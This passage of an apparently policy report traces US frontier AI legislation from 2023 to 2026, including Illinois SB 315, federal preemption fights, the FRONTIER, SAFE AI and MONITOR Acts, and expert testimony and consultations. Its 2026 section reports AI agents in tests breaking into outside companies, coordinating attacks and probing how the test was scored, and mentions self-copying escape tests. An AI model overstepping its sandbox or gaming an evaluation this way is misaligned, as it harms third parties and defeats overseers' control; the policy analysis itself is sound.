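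The objections had not changed. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. TechNet complained that Illinois would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. Commenters on the California report had also called the field immature, and Bennett had answered them by giving the market until 2030 to develop. Illinois gave it only until January 2028, about eighteen months after the signing. A sudden increase in qualified auditors cannot explain why the clause passed.

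The companies that would pay for the audits had changed their position. Anthropic supported SB 315 and sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and was absent from the list of SB 53's supporters, also endorsed the bill. Trade associations could no longer claim to speak for the developers that the law was most likely to cover, and legislators from both parties could vote for it without appearing to oppose the industry.

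By 2026 California law already required these developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Auditing their compliance with those frameworks added expense but no new safety standard. A company that expected to pass might welcome a report that distinguished it from a careless rival.

OpenAI may also have endorsed SB 315 to show that it accepted some regulation, though nobody has documented this as its reason. According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, the company had earlier supported an Illinois bill that would have let developers escape liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, who leads its policy work, later called that blanket support for the bill an oversight and denied that OpenAI had ever backed the liability shield.

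Recent events strengthened the problem stream. At the signing, Didech cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility that had used AI. He also cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which the company had judged too dangerous to release. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters had been able to offer mostly forecasts and laboratory tests.

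Pritzker also had less to lose than Newsom, because none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in Illinois and a threat to leave the state would have had little effect. At the signing he accused Congress and the president of failing to pass similar legislation because "many are captive to special interests". The dispute with Washington gave Pritzker, a Democrat, a political reason to sign, but it can't explain why a House with many Republicans voted unanimously. The companies' endorsements and the narrow scope of the audits probably did more to win Republican votes.

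Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. California's experts had argued in 2025 that a state needs both, and Illinois was the first state to enact independent verification.

### Who carried the text

The legal texts show clearly that the states copied one another, but less clearly who did the copying. All three laws share definitions, and Illinois also has California's framework, New York's penalties and reporting deadline, and Didech's audits. According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. Several contributors to the Carnegie report also worked on the California report, so they have an interest in that account, but the wording of the laws supports it.

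No document names a single person or group who took the text from state to state, but public documents are enough to explain these steps. Legislators could read one another's bills, and their staff did. Bennett compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act point by point, and the working group cited Bores's and Didech's bills. Hochul's negotiators could consult California's finished statute.

National advocacy groups carried experience from one campaign to the next. Encode Justice sponsored both California bills, and its counsel, Nathan Calvin, had worked on SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund before joining Encode. People like him knew which clauses had lost votes in 2024. Anthropic supported bills in both California and Illinois, and it had suggested the first revenue test in SB 53. The opponents were also national groups. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications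 Industry Association fought the same provisions in both states, and each side could tell legislators what had happened elsewhere.

Companies and legislators favored a common text for different reasons. A developer that must comply in three states saves money if the rules match, and matching rules also weaken the case for stricter ones in a fourth. Legislators wanted influence beyond their borders. Carson reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework. They work like one for the companies the firm advises on compliance, but any of the three legislatures can amend its own law, and Congress can override all of them. Didech said that state laws like his would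 make Congress more likely to pass one of its own.

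## Washington, 2023 to 2026: hearings, orders and bills without a statute

Congress began debating a law on frontier AI about nine months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one. President Biden put a compute threshold and the sharing of test results into an executive order, and later bills added the third idea, incident reports. Without a statute, the federal government relied on executive orders and agreements with companies, which a president can drop without asking Congress.

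### What the 2023 window produced

ChatGPT drew attention to AI in Washington as it did in Brussels, but Congress had no half-finished law to amend. According to CSIS, OpenAI was then openly calling for the licensing of powerful models, as its chief executive did before a Senate committee in May 2023. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short outline of a licensing law. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, invited company heads, researchers and campaigners to nine closed forums that autumn. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan that left the drafting of legislation to the committees.

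The White House moved sooner than Congress because it needed no votes. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test new models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights against theft, and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September.

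The commitments contained a rough precursor to the compute threshold. They applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then on the market, which the text listed as GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Companies would have found it hard to tell which new models met that description, and nobody had the job of checking. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 replaced the comparison with a numerical compute threshold.

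The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers above the order's threshold had to tell the Department of Commerce about their current and planned training runs, how they protected the weights, and how their models had performed in red-team tests. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order mostly left the choice of tests to the developer, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but had not finished it when the administration changed.

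An executive order suits a short policy window because the president doesn't have to assemble a coalition, but for the same reason few people have a stake in defending it. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. No court or member of Congress could have prevented this. The revocation left supporters of reporting requirements with no official process to join, unlike Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which had obliged him to explain himself and commission a report.

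The AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It existed through administrative decisions. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved a bill in July 2024 to establish it in law, but the full Senate never voted on the bill.

### Preemption without a replacement

In 2025 the administration and its allies in Congress treated state regulation, rather than dangerous models, as the main problem. That May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place.

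The choice of a budget bill was tactical, because under a procedure called reconciliation the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs in practice. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a ban on state laws was an obvious target. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported in *The moratorium fight continues* that the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get round the rule in June by rewriting the ban as a condition of funding, so that states wanting money from a federal broadband programme would have to comply.

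The change made the ban easier to defend under Senate procedure, but state officials of both parties still objected to losing their powers. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again at the end of the year through the annual defence bill. Congress passed that bill without the ban, but with rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, as Tech Policy Press reported. Meanwhile, wider technology bills were splitting the parties over the same question of federal and state power.

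Trump then acted without Congress, in an order of 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and again used broadband money to put pressure on states. A president cannot cancel state laws himself, so the order's effect depended on judges agreeing or states giving in. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. By then, the law firm Steptoe (2025), which tracks AI bills in Congress, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

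The campaign for preemption unintentionally led to proposals for federal safety rules. Congress had rejected preemption that offered nothing in return, so anyone who still wanted a single national rule had to propose one. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, offered safety duties in exchange for three years of preemption. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its preemption clause focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

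Critics objected to the terms of the exchange between preemption and safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would do more harm than its safety rules would do good. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. The package was meant to win votes from both sides, but at first it drew opposition from industry, civil society and organised labour (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

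The usual argument for preemption is that companies cannot follow fifty different rulebooks. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office used it in July, saying that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The worry is reasonable for AI law as a whole, including chatbots, hiring tools and deepfakes. It is weaker for frontier safety because the three state laws already largely match, although any of the states could change its own.

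### How the problem changed in 2026

For months, Bullock writes, officials in the Trump administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to block state safety laws. They began to speak and act differently in April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Mythos was partly a focusing event and partly an indicator. Nobody had been hurt, but the danger came from a model that already existed, and Anthropic had held it back despite a commercial reason to sell it.

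Trump signed an executive order on AI in the first days of June, the same week Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill. According to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax, the order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. It assigned the reviews to CAISI, which Gizmodo pointed out had no funding without congressional approval. The draft bill included $300 million and would have had CAISI evaluate frontier models for three years. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte to write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

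On the same day, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to report the most serious to congressional leaders. Commerce would decide which models the duty covers, so the statute would not have to set a compute figure.

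These proposals were already circulating in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Legislators were probably more troubled by the finding that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated the attack without OpenAI stopping them.

A single break-in could have passed as one company's mistake. Over the next two months, however, other companies made similar disclosures:

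- **Anthropic** disclosed its four break-ins by Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. It judged that they had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.
- **Meta** confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).
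- **Google** did so too, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Birkland's conditions for an effective focusing event explain why these incidents mattered. AI was already on the public's mind, the companies had confirmed the cause, and organised groups were ready with demands. On 16 September a coalition that included ARI cited the summer's incidents in a letter to Senate leaders. The incidents had no identifiable victims, such as the passengers of a crashed aircraft, so they troubled specialists and officials more than voters.

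The break-in did not produce the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. House staff had its text ready on 22 July, and Obernolte's office described it as part of the Great American AI Act framework, which dated from early June. The break-in did add demands to proposals already in circulation. Members introduced the "kill switch" bill, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supported it, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the act, wanted to add language on containing models and have a committee vote on the bill in September. This is the clearest case of a member of Congress proposing a clause because of the break-in.

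The companies' positions also shifted. On 15 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had not previously supported such a federal requirement, and it backed only parts of the bill. Opposing outside checks would have been hard to explain after the break-in, and OpenAI had already accepted yearly audits in Illinois.

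### Agreements in place of law

While Congress debated, the administration extended its own arrangements. In September it reached an accord with six AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the Transformer newsletter, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that by early December the administration had a body called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also write that a licensing bill would in effect put the administration's current approach into law, which implies that the leading developers already wait for the government's agreement before releasing a model.

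If so, Washington had acquired a stronger check on releases than any American state had, without a statute. A voluntary arrangement can be hard for companies to decline when the government buys their products and has already designated one of them a supply-chain risk. But companies and the public have few rights under such an arrangement. No legislature has defined what counts as a dangerous model or how long officials may take, and a company that thinks a refusal is political has no special procedure for challenging it.

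The auditors' deadline could help supporters of a statute, much as the companies' safety frameworks helped Wiener, because opponents can no longer argue that outside auditing is impossible once developers employ auditors. It could also weaken the case for legislation, since windows often close when officials believe they have dealt with the problem. The 2023 commitments were followed by an order, then by nothing for more than a year. ARI (2026) and its allies wrote in their September letter that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

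### The bills compared

By early December five versions of a federal frontier law were in circulation. The table shows where they differ most.

| Text | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a model | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The developer tests; auditors check compliance every year; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, by temporary emergency order | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
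| Senate draft, September 2026 | In dispute | The government; the company can go to federal court | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce | Survive; states may go further |
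| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Stronger laws survive |

The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published text of the bills. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its heavier duties depend on revenue and AI development spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending would therefore be a large developer under this bill, but would not face the main duties in California, where the revenue test is $500 million.

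Large developers would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses, to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. An IVO would report at least every six months. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This system comes closer than any state law to the outside standards that Anderljung and his co-authors proposed in 2023.

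The standard is loose, however. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the test is whether risk mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has $20 billion in anticipated benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so on simple arithmetic the model would pass. The bill does not prescribe a formula, so a verifier could reject this reasoning. But the most capable models have the largest anticipated benefits, so the standard would tend to allow the most risk where the danger is greatest.

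The bill's emergency power is narrow. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the government would bear the burden of justifying the order, and violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. Because no federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, these safeguards for companies would also limit the informal influence that the administration was acquiring.

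Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model unless the government stopped it. The MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in the Senate on 3 December, would reverse that default, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which nobody may release an advanced model without approval. The difference matters when verifiers are slow or the evidence is unclear, because a company could then release its model under the FRONTIER Act but not under the MONITOR Act. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside the companies were among the most promising suggestions, and that only legislation could require every company to accept them.

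Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to Hashim and colleagues' summary of the draft, government officials would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as release, and models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require companies to observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. That would let it ban fully automated AI research, a power no other law or bill described here grants.

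The main objection to verifiers hired by developers is that they depend on the company for their fees. Government testers would not, but they would need expertise that the government may not have, and CAISI's funding was still pending in Congress. The draft's delayed start is a weakness. The Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, so a law passed in January 2027 would not take full effect until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, still rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three current bills. The sponsors present it as a minimum for the states to build on. Maloy said that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

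Senate negotiators considered a different approach in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. A duty of care would probably leave courts to set much of the standard, since they normally decide what a reasonable company should have done.

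Incident reporting has received the least attention in the later bills. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer with good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred would have 72 hours to report it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and 24 hours to tell the police if lives were in danger. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. The SAFE AI outline also requires incident reports. Trahan's revised bill keeps "Reporting" in its full name, but Transformer's comparison of the December bills does not discuss deadlines or triggers for any of them, and the Senate negotiators had yet to publish theirs.

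The wording of the July FRONTIER Act would have made more difference than its deadline. The bill counts loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody is injured, so a developer would probably have to report an escape like the one in July, which the three state laws would probably not cover. But the developer would be exempt if its model had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold by regulation, but lowering it would take another act of Congress.

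Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. He warned that a weak law might end the period of attention and prevent a stronger one. Supporters of an early compromise can reply that amending a modest statute is easier than passing a first one, as Illinois showed by building on California's law. That holds only if the federal law leaves states free to go further, which the preemption clauses in the earlier bills would have prevented.

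### Why the bills did not pass

In 2026, committees approved AI bills more readily than the House scheduled them for a vote. None of the eleven that Saxena counted had reached the floor by mid-September, and the FRONTIER Act was at an earlier stage. On 23 July the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, each for the parts within its jurisdiction. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, while Obernolte's bill on CAISI had gone through Science. Both committees have a say in the text, and a disagreement between them can delay the bill before any vote.

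The Senate had a similar bottleneck in Cruz's Commerce Committee. Before the August recess, he cancelled a session to amend and vote on bills, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold another. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. As of 4 December, Transformer counted only one bipartisan frontier bill, the SAFE AI Act in the House, which had one Republican sponsor.

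Preemption accounts for part of this. Trahan's revised bill, whose summary she released on 19 November according to Targeted News Service, would no longer override stronger state laws. That made it easier for safety groups to support, but Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original with her, had not formally joined it. ARI's advertisements in June may have influenced Trahan, but the change is weak evidence of that because five months, the break-ins and an election came in between.

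The congressional term ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats then take control of Congress, so committee chairs will change. In Kingdon's theory, this turnover is a predictable window in the politics stream. Members of both parties have reason to use it. A poll by Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. In essays for the same publication, Trahan urged Democrats not to wait until the 2028 election, and Moran told Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards.

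The new majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. In September the Republican negotiators in the Senate were willing to let the government block dangerous models as part of a bill that preempted state laws. The three bills that remained in December would let the government block models without preempting state laws, and their sponsors don't yet know how many Republicans will vote for that.

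## Consultations, testimony, expert reports and campaigns: what each achieved

In the summer of 2023, witnesses asked the Senate for licensing, mandatory tests and independent audits. Those ideas reappeared in the bills of December 2026. Other experts answered consultations, wrote reports, signed open letters or took jobs in legislators' offices. Some of this work changed legal texts, more of it made new ideas familiar, and very little put frontier AI on a government's agenda.

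### Consultation replies and public comments

In a consultation, a government publishes a draft or a list of questions, and anyone may reply before officials decide. American law requires federal agencies to invite and consider comments on proposals for most binding rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection.

Officials usually consult on subjects they have already chosen, so most replies arrive after a policy window has opened. A reply can still point out that a draft omits something, as researchers in Cambridge and Valencia did with the AI Act in 2021, but no binding duty based on a model's own abilities followed until after ChatGPT's release.

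*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence that commenters send to American agencies. The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and found 208 notices that might concern AI. They kept the 40, from ten agencies, that dealt mainly with AI and led to a response such as a report or guidance. Those notices drew 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after they removed duplicates, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages. They tested a language model against comments they had labelled by hand, used it to extract the citations, and then compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

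| Commenter | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) | Legal sources (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Difference from business not statistically significant.

A business comment of average length contained about four citations, mostly to websites. This is evidence against one version of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical material. Trade associations cited far more law than the firms they represent, which suggests that firms leave the legal arguments to them.

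Commenters of all kinds cited their own work, and more than half of the 779 that Tran and colleagues checked did so at least once. However, 38 of them accounted for 55% of all these self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. About 42% of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which had not yet been through peer review, so comments can bring new findings to officials quickly.

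The political scientist Roger Pielke coined the term "honest broker" for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker. Tran and colleagues apply it to civil society groups because those groups cite many kinds of source. That seems too generous, because an advocacy group can cite fifty varied papers in support of one conclusion, and the team did not record which options each comment supported. The team also could not measure the comments' effect on regulators, partly because many of the notices have not led to a rule.

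The team's review of research on other federal rules found that agencies do respond to comments, and that businesses with ample resources influence final rules more than others do. Mass campaigns of near-identical comments have little measurable effect. Former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said that they valued data and technical recommendations. But in a 2026 study of 854 rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. He argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect a rule in court. An agency's mention of an expert's comment is therefore weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule.

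Consultations on AI policy have had even less visible effect. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three of them:

- **United States.** Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to consult on models with downloadable weights. The department asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions and received 326 comments in five weeks, three-quarters of them from individuals.
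- **Colombia.** The science ministry took comments on its AI roadmap for nine days, and 73 people replied. It published the final version six days after the deadline.
- **Australia.** The government received 510 written submissions over two months and also held a town hall and several round tables.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments changed policy in response. This is slightly harsh on Australia, which credited submissions when it set up a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards, though that is a modest result for 510 submissions. In the American case, a president had already put the subject on the agenda, so comments could not have opened that policy window.

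The European record shows what commenters wanted more clearly than what they obtained. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyses 505 replies to the Commission's 2020 consultation, held the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Every type of organisation supported some regulation. Businesses were less worried about AI than other respondents and wanted looser rules, and the gap was widest in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. So the Commission knew before drafting that few would oppose having a law and that the dispute would be over how strict to make it.

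*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, compared replies to the same consultation with the final Act. Claims about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility matched the legal text more closely than broad ethical or strategic claims did. This resemblance does not prove influence, because any law consists mostly of duties and procedures, and the Commission might have written the same provisions without the replies. The result is still useful to people replying to consultations, because a drafter can do more with a suggested reporting duty than with an appeal to human dignity.

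### What witnesses asked the Senate for

At a hearing, an expert speaks to legislators and reporters at the same time. The committee's chair chooses the subject and usually most of the witnesses, so a hearing is a sign that the issue is on the agenda. Testimony can change which solution legislators attach to the problem.

In 2023 and 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at the first, on 16 May 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that his written recommendations proposed licensing or registration for models above a certain level of ability. He also wanted developers to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. Under questioning he also suggested independent audits and a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences. One test he gave as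 an example was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

Another witness that day, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, the approach the European Commission took in its 2021 proposal.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified on 25 July beside Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described six months of work with biosecurity specialists, which found that then-current models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in causing biological harm, but incompletely and unreliably. He expected that within two to three years models without safeguards might supply all of them. The forecast was not far off, since twenty-two months later Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it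 could not rule out that the model had reached the level of capability the company had defined as dangerous.

Amodei asked for tests at regular checkpoints during training and for a law requiring models to pass before release. He warned that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this might be necessary. He also told senators that the science of testing was in its infancy and asked them to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to improve it.

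In his testimony, he estimated that training algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in July 2023 would take about 10^25 by the end of 2026, so better algorithms alone would bring it from the American threshold down to the European one. Congress would therefore have needed a plan for lowering any compute threshold it fixed in 2023, and legislators later met this problem.

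| Proposal in 2023 | Who made it | Where it reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for models above a level of ability | Altman | Outline by Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023; MONITOR Act, December 2026 |
| Tests that a model must pass before release | Altman, Amodei | SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 |
| Independent audits | Altman, Amodei | SB 1047; Illinois law; FRONTIER Act |
| Publication of test results | Altman | Summaries under the California, New York and Illinois laws |
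| Tests at checkpoints during training | Amodei | Trigger points in the EU's Code of Practice |
| Rules for particular uses only | Montgomery | None of the frontier bills |

An idea's reappearance does not prove influence, because the 2023 papers on model evaluation had already circulated several of these ideas. The case for influence is strongest in the first row. Blumenthal opened the July hearing by listing licensing and outside testing among the standards on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. He and Hawley published their outline about six weeks later. The same senators had heard the proposal, endorsed it and included it in their outline within four months, but the outline never became law.

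In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported regulation, but senators had no detailed bill. By the time Congress had detailed bills, Sam Altman, its most prominent witness, had changed his message. He returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic moved back towards its original position, asking Congress in June 2026 for mandatory tests, a review of the results by an independent evaluator, and penalties tied to worldwide revenue (Quartz, 2026).

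Critics see the hearings differently. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read the record of all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted statements into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated:

- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Nobody can stop its development.
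- American companies are building it in line with American values, so heavy regulation would help China.

She argues that these beliefs rest on speculation and distract from present harms, including discrimination and environmental damage. Senators often dropped the caveats. Altman said OpenAI's systems might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet, whereas Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

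Leach's clearest example of an effect on policy concerns the proposal to pause AI development. Blumenthal acknowledged that experts had asked for a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush. Bengio and Russell, who both testified that day, had signed the letter calling for the pause, but the subcommittee did not treat a pause as a serious option.

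Her broader argument is weaker. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI down, but Altman proposed licensing, which can do that, and Blumenthal put it in his outline. Amodei wrote that he accepted a slowdown. Her count of industry witnesses is also unclear. She counts ten of sixteen, although 21 people testified, and she lists Bengio as partly in the technology industry. The analysis covers one subcommittee and does not compare the testimony with the text of any bill. It is good evidence of which ideas sounded reasonable at the hearings, and making ideas sound reasonable is part of what Kingdon meant by softening up.

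### Expert reports and help with drafting

Expert reports have had the most visible influence on the text of laws, mainly for practical reasons. Officials who have decided to legislate often need definitions, numbers and a public justification within weeks, and a report can supply all three. Governments also tend to commission reports once a subject is contentious, as Newsom did after vetoing SB 1047. Technical details attract less opposition than the decision to legislate, because few voters have a view on how to define a large training run.

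California provides the best evidence linking experts to legislative text. The findings of SB 53 repeat a phrase from the working group's report, and a committee analysis credits the group for specific amendments. In Brussels, the Spanish Presidency explained its compute threshold by referring to researchers' use of such proxies. A member of the European Parliament proposed a version of the Future of Life Institute's definition of general-purpose AI in a draft opinion. In each case, an official or at least dated document records the link.

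Most experts who offer legal wording do less well. Bas put proposed paragraphs for the AI Act on the first page of his October 2023 paper, and the Act followed him in substance on two points. He had complained that no version of the law adequately covered providers' duties after release, such as reporting serious incidents, and the Presidency's November draft required such reports. He had also asked the negotiators not to exempt powerful open models, and the final exemption for open models excludes those with systemic risk.

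Elsewhere the negotiators departed from Bas's proposals. He wanted independent experts to evaluate the models, but the Act allows internal testing. He wanted an AI Office with its own legal personality, but the Act placed the office inside the Commission. None of his paragraphs became law as he wrote them. His risk-management paragraph overlaps with the Act, but it closely follows the article on foundation models that Parliament had adopted in June, so the similar wording doesn't show that he influenced the law.

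Bommasani and colleagues similarly checked their own Stanford proposal of December 2023 against the final Act. They found that both had two tiers and that both simplified the summary of training data by dropping Parliament's specific reference to copyright. The proposal cannot be credited with the two tiers, because the Presidency had proposed tiers in October. The Stanford group also helped legislators see what their draft would require of real companies. One day after Parliament adopted its position, the group published an assessment of how far the major developers already met the proposed duties.

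Aaronson and Moreno warn that officials who struggle to understand AI rely on people who have developed it or invested in it, and who often have an interest in the outcome. Newsom's working group largely avoided this problem, but its report influenced SB 53 mostly through its definitions and its reasons for acting. Outside evaluation, which the report supported and which would have cost companies more, was dropped from the bill in the final week. Expert reports influenced legislation through policy windows that others had opened, and they had the most influence where companies had little to lose.

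### Open letters and public statements

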